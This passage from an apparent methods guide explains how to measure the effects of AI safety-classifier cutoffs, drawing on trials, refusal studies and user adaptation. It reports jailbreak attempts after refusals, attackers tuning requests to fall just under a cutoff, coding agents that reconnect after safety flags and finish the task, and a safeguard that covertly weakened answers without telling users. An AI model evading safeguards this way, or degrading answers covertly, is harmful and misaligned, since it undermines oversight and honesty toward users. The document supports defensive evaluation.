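*The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (Dempsey, Liao and colleagues, 2017) adapts the micro-randomized trial to risky moments that occur rarely. In a ten-day study of people trying to quit smoking, wearable sensors classify each person as stressed or not stressed every minute. Most minutes are not stressful, so if a reminder were equally likely at every minute, nearly all reminders would arrive at calm times. The study sets the probabilities so that each person gets an average of 1.5 reminders a day in each state. After a reminder, the person can't receive another for an hour.

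A safeguard experiment could similarly use higher firing probabilities in the rarer risk bands, and then pause experimental firings for a user for a day after each one. The pause limits the burden on any one person, but it also makes the probability depend on the user's history, so the log has to record a probability of 0 during the pause.

Dempsey and colleagues define the effect of a reminder by comparing a reminder followed by an hour without another to an hour with none. They warn that estimating the effect of a treatment pattern very different from the trial's can require an impossibly large sample. A developer therefore can't learn much about users who meet a refusal every few minutes from an experiment with occasional, isolated firings.

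Repeated draws can also show whether an effect wears off. The trial protocol *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* includes a plan to check whether people start ignoring reminders as the study goes on, and users might get used to refusals too. Randomising whole accounts is better for slow outcomes, such as whether people still use the product months later. The review *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* similarly distinguishes micro-randomised trials, which measure short-term responses, from ordinary trials, which measure the longer-term effect of a whole programme.

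### Changing the cutoff only when the evidence is good enough

After the experiment, the cutoff with the best estimated result may not be the best cutoff, because the best of many noisy estimates is often best by luck. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) simulated a case in which the existing policy was the best available. Choosing the largest estimated gain led to a worse policy more than 80% of the time.

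They propose keeping the old cutoff unless the data show, at a chosen error rate, that a new one is better. The procedure works as follows:

1. Set aside a random fifth of the data and use it to pick one or more promising cutoffs.
2. On the other four fifths, estimate how much each of these cutoffs improves on the old one, with a lower confidence bound. If there are several, widen the bounds to allow for the number of tests.
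3. Adopt a cutoff only if its lower bound is above zero. If none passes, change nothing.

The method needs overlap, but only for scores between the old and new cutoffs, and a randomised band provides exactly that.

Such tests often miss real improvements. In the comparisons by Cho and colleagues, an older test with a guarantee for any sample size never approved a new cutoff, even though at least half of the candidates were better than the existing policy. At a 5% error rate, the new methods approved a new cutoff more than twice as often as an older t-test method in two simulated settings, and about 50% more often on data from a French job-counselling experiment.

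Suppose that in the invented log one harm is as bad as 50 firings, so λ = 0.02. Lowering the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.70 adds 4,000 firings, which are as bad as 80 harms, and averts 120 harms, for a net gain of 40. If the developer fires the safeguard on a random half of the requests in the band and reserves a fifth of the data for choosing the cutoff, the change has only about a 33% chance of passing the test. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 17,400 requests in the band instead of 4,000. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the lower cutoff is worse.

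When the data are poor, the developer's default cutoff tends to stay in place. If the default is the looser cutoff, harmful requests keep getting through until someone proves that stopping them is worth the disruption. For catastrophic harms, it makes more sense to start with the stricter cutoff and require evidence before loosening it. Anthropic took this approach with its biology safeguards for Fable 5.

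## When users change their behaviour in response

Every estimate so far takes the requests in the log and changes how often the safeguard fires on them, which assumes that a stricter safeguard would receive the same requests. For example, the formula for ψ(δ) averages over the features X of the logged requests, so it is correct only if X has the same distribution under the new policy. Estimates with a time window relax the assumption a little, because they allow for changes in a user's next few requests after a logged firing.

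The assumption can fail in three ways. Users may reword a blocked request or leave. Users may also learn roughly where the cutoff lies and send different requests from the start, even if the safeguard has never fired on them. Finally, when the safeguard fires on one account, it may affect other accounts, which statisticians call interference.

The requests users send can change a lot while the model stays the same. In Kireyev's data, one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% of prompts in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024, so a forecast of March's refusal rate from November's log would have been far too low. Adding the date to the analysis barely changed the estimated effect of a refusal, which suggests that the content and riskiness of the prompts already accounted for the change over time.

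### What people do after a refusal

Kireyev obtained reasonably precise estimates for 13 of 19 combinations of model and user group. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six estimates were compatible with no effect. The effect depended on the users as well as the model. A refusal from GPT-4o lowered that chance by 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample of risky conversations from the same website. So if a stricter safeguard drives away some kinds of user, the average effect of a refusal will change.

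Most users who keep writing after a refusal still want what the model refused. Kireyev used a language model to classify 3,046 messages that users sent after a refusal. Of those that contained any text, 58% retried or rephrased the request and another 20% were jailbreak attempts, compared with 6.5% after an ordinary answer. A developer therefore can't treat every further message as a sign that the user is satisfied.

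Smaller studies have found other reactions. According to *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), which examined students' chats, students could predict after only a few encounters when ChatGPT would decline and how it would word the reply. Some rewrote their requests, while one replied with an insult and left. These refusals were mostly about things ChatGPT couldn't do, such as see an image. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) describes people who turned to chatbots for mental health support. After a refusal, some came to accept it, some gave up on the chatbot, and one switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, though OpenAI's log would show only that this person had left.

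Sometimes the "user" is software. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of AI coding agents, triggered the developers' own safeguards during its tests. OpenAI's coding tool reconnected automatically after a flag, and 25 of 43 flagged trials resumed and finished. Every refusal from an Anthropic model ended the trial. A firing can therefore add several requests to the log or end the task, depending on the tool, and a software update could suddenly change how thousands of accounts react.

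### When refusals become more common

Reactions may also depend on how often refusals happen. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 US adults an AI system's responses to 18 factual questions. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the responses were refusals, with or without a short reason. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for refusals:

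| | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 refusals in 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 refusals in 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason helped when refusals were infrequent, but with four refusals the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant. A developer who measured reactions to explained refusals while they were rare could therefore be too optimistic about how users would react to a stricter safeguard. The additional refusals did not lower participants' satisfaction with the answers they did get, or how accurate they rated those answers.

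These results may not apply to safeguards. The system refused 11% or 22% of questions, far more than a typical safeguard does, and claimed that it lacked information or had found conflicting information. The researchers chose the questions and prepared the responses in advance, so participants could not reword them.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied the style of safety refusals. Their 480 participants rated 3,840 responses to requests with a harmless or harmful motive. A vague, general answer produced less than half as much negative feeling as a flat refusal, while the motive made almost no difference. But the researchers assigned the motives, so we learn little from this about real attackers. Each participant saw each style of refusal only once and reported whether they would be willing to use the system again, so the study couldn't measure adaptation or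 actual use.

### The effect of the threshold itself

All these studies look at people who have received a refusal, but a cutoff can also influence people who never cross it. Imai and colleagues show how to measure this influence, which they call the incentive-response effect, when a researcher has randomly assigned people different cutoffs.

Their example is a scholarship experiment that Berry, Kim and Son ran in Malawi in 2015. A randomly chosen group of students could win about $9.70, a substantial sum there, by scoring in the top 15% on an exam in June. A control group had no such offer. The winners received the money in October, and all the students took another test the following March.

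The money might have improved the March scores, for example by paying for textbooks. The offer might also have affected students who won nothing, either by motivating them or by setting a target that seemed out of reach. Imai and colleagues separate the two effects as follows:

1. In the scholarship group, compare the March scores of students just above and just below the cutoff. The jump is the effect of receiving the money, as in an ordinary regression discontinuity.
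2. Find the cutoff's rank in that group. Here, about 89% of the students in the analysis scored below it.
3. Find the students at the same rank in the control group.
4. Subtract their average March score from that of the scholarship students just below the cutoff. Neither group received money, so the difference is the incentive-response effect.

The total effect of the policy on students at the cutoff is the sum of the two effects.

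Step 3 matches students by rank because the offer may have changed their June scores. It relies on rank invariance, the assumption that the offer can raise or lower scores but can't change the order of the students. We need this assumption even with random assignment, because we never see what a student at the cutoff would have scored without the offer.

These are the estimates for sixth-grade students, in the units of the March test score, with 95% intervals. The two columns use different rules for choosing how many students near the cutoff to include.

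| | Rule suited to the whole curve | Rule suited to the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the money | 0.418 (−1.01 to 1.73) | 0.424 (0.60 to 3.02) |
| Incentive response | −1.073 (−1.63 to −0.05) | −1.109 (−2.67 to −1.32) |
| Total | −0.655 (−1.67 to 0.71) | −0.685 (−1.26 to 0.89) |

(The intervals include a correction for bias that the estimates do not, so an estimate can fall outside its own interval.)

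The incentive-response effect is negative and more than twice as large as the benefit of the money. An ordinary discontinuity analysis would have found only the benefit and made the scholarship look like a good idea. The offer also seems to have affected students well below the cutoff, with estimates of −0.39 at the 40th percentile and −0.78 at the 80th. Discouragement is a plausible explanation, because the offer lowered June scores across nearly the whole range, and motivation fell among all but the students who started out strongest.

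The evidence for a negative response is stronger than the evidence that the scholarship did harm overall, because both intervals for the total effect include zero. Imai and colleagues chose the sixth grade for their main analysis because the contrast between the two effects was especially clear there, so the contrast may well be smaller in other cases.

They also relax rank invariance. Students may change places, provided that those at the cutoff would have had the same rank on average without the offer. A second condition is that, once we know a student's rank without the offer, knowing their rank with it does not help predict how they would have scored in March without the offer. The estimated incentive-response effect then lies between −1.50 and −1.07, before allowing for sampling error.

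### Applying this to a safeguard

A developer could randomly assign some accounts a cutoff of 0.80 and others a cutoff of 0.70, and keep the cutoffs in place long enough for users to notice. In the stricter group, the jump in outcomes at 0.70 would show the effect of a firing. The developer would also compare requests just below 0.70 in that group with requests of the same rank in the other group. The safeguard lets both through, so any difference would come from how people respond to the stricter policy. For example, a security researcher who expects to be blocked might stop asking the model even harmless network questions.

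The parallel doesn't extend to rank invariance, because attackers have a reason to lower their scores and most other users don't. Suppose one group of users has a cutoff of 0.80, another has a cutoff of 0.70, and each group sends 10,000 requests. In the 0.80 group, 200 requests score 0.70 or more, including 20 from attackers that score about 0.75. In the 0.70 group, the attackers change their requests so that they score 0.69, and nobody else changes anything.

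In the stricter group, 180 requests now score 0.70 or more, and the attackers' requests are just below the cutoff. Requests of the same rank in the other group come mostly from non-attackers. Someone using the method would therefore conclude that the stricter cutoff made users more harmful, even though the same 20 attacks got through in both groups. A forecast from the old log would also be wrong, because it would count all 20 attacks as blocked.

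The students also took one exam each and knew the score they needed, whereas users choose how many requests to send and have to infer the cutoff from what the safeguard blocks. Imai and colleagues point out that discontinuity methods can work when people partly influence their scores, but not when they control them precisely. A user who can keep trying until a request passes comes closer to precise control than a student in an exam.

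A developer who only needs to choose between the two cutoffs can avoid the rank assumption by comparing total harm per account in the two groups. In the example, this comparison would correctly show that the stricter cutoff stopped none of the 20 attacks. If the developer can't randomize, Imai and colleagues suggest a 2025 method by M. Liao that compares two groups before and after a change. The method assumes that similar people in both groups would have followed the same trend without the change.

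### Anthropic's switch to a visible safeguard

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the model had a safeguard that deliberately weakened its answers to requests that seemed to involve building advanced AI models, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible by sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notifying the user each time.

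Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic reasoned that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible one can target requests more narrowly, with very few false positives. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Anthropic therefore expected people to change what they tried if the safeguard was visible, which would make it harder to build a robust safeguard that didn't block harmless requests.

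A log from the invisible version would be a poor basis for predicting the effects of the visible one. Users who don't know that the safeguard has fired can't respond to a notice, although they may see that an answer is bad. The critics had no reliable way to tell whether the safeguard had ever fired on them, so they were reacting to the policy itself, much like the students who won no scholarship.

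Anthropic's statements are predictions, and the company doesn't seem to have published figures that would test them. A comparison would be difficult anyway, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12 and the switch also replaced weakened answers with answers from another model. To study visibility, a developer could keep the classifier and the fallback the same and randomly vary how much the notice explains, while still telling every affected user that the classifier fired.

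### When one account affects another

So far, we have assumed that a request's potential outcomes depend only on firings on the same account. With interference, account i's outcome depends on the decisions for every account, so we would have to write Y_i(a₁, …, a_n) instead of Y_i(a_i). Interference occurs, for example, when OpenAI suspends a whole organization. It also occurs when users share accounts, pass requests to colleagues or tell one another what the safeguard blocks.

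Interference can bias even a randomized experiment. Suppose two groups of 1,000 accounts would each cause 40 harms under the old cutoff. The new cutoff prevents 20 harms in its group, but in 10 of those cases a colleague in the old-cutoff group sends the request instead and gets an answer. The groups then cause 20 and 50 harms, a difference of 30. If every account had the new cutoff, the colleagues' requests would fail too, and the reduction would be 20 per 1,000 accounts.

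The error can also come from what people learn after launch. A full launch gives many more people a reason to look for a way around the safeguard than a small experiment does, and anyone who finds one can share it. Anthropic has proposed rating jailbreaks partly by "discoverability", or how easily someone else could obtain the technique. The more discoverable a jailbreak is, the less a developer can rely on a result from a small experiment.

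Ignoring repeat users can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Kireyev estimated that refusals by one version of GPT-3.5 raised the chance of another message by 8.2 percentage points. Treating every conversation as independent gave an interval of 6.0 to 10.3, but grouping conversations by user widened it to −5.9 to 22.2. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to 1.9 points and was also compatible with no effect. Grouping by user corrects the standard error but, as Kireyev notes, doesn't remove interference.

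### Measuring adaptation

The developer can **randomize whole accounts or organizations**, choosing a unit large enough to contain most of the interference. If colleagues share requests, that unit should be the organization. The developer can also measure interference by applying the new cutoff to no accounts in some organizations, half in others, and all in the rest. If accounts on the old cutoff behave differently in the half-switched organizations than in those where no account switched, the cause is interference.

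The experiment needs to run long enough for ordinary users to encounter the safeguard. At δ = 3, the safeguard in the running example fires on about one request in 244, so someone who sends ten requests a day would trigger it about every 24 days. In a two-week experiment, more than half of such users would never trigger it, even if firings were spread evenly across users. Attackers looking for the cutoff may adapt within hours, so the benefits of a stricter safeguard could shrink long before most other users notice it.

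**Comparing early and late effects.** Comparing successive versions of a product isn't enough to show whether users adapt. Kireyev's estimates of how many users leave after a refusal fell from 17.4 points to 13.4 and then 9.8 across three versions of GPT-4. Users may have been getting used to refusals, but the models and the users also changed, and the estimates' intervals overlap.

A better design starts some accounts on the new cutoff later than others. Here are invented results, as harms per 10,000 accounts:

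| | Week 1 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Old cutoff throughout | 40 | 40 |
| New cutoff from week 1 | 24 | 34 |
| New cutoff from week 8 | 40 | 28 |

The new cutoff averts 16 harms in its first week. By week 8, it averts only 12 among accounts that have just started, probably because users have learned from one another or the attacks have changed. It averts only 6 among accounts with eight weeks' experience, so the users' own experience seems to have lowered the number by another 6. The developer should keep counting accounts whose users have left, because otherwise the later figures would describe only the people who tolerate refusals.

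**The estimate from the log is best reported as a short-run figure.** For the running example, the developer could report that tripling the odds of firing would at first avert about 56 harms per million requests, if people keep sending the same requests. Kireyev recommends repeating this kind of estimate periodically, for example every quarter, because users and their prompts change.

The developer can also calculate how much adaptation it would take to make the stricter safeguard no longer worthwhile. If one harm is as bad as 50 firings, the 1,648 extra firings are as bad as 33 harms. The stricter safeguard would then remain worthwhile unless adaptation cancelled more than about 42% of the 56 harms averted. If blocked users keep trying and set off more firings, that threshold is lower.
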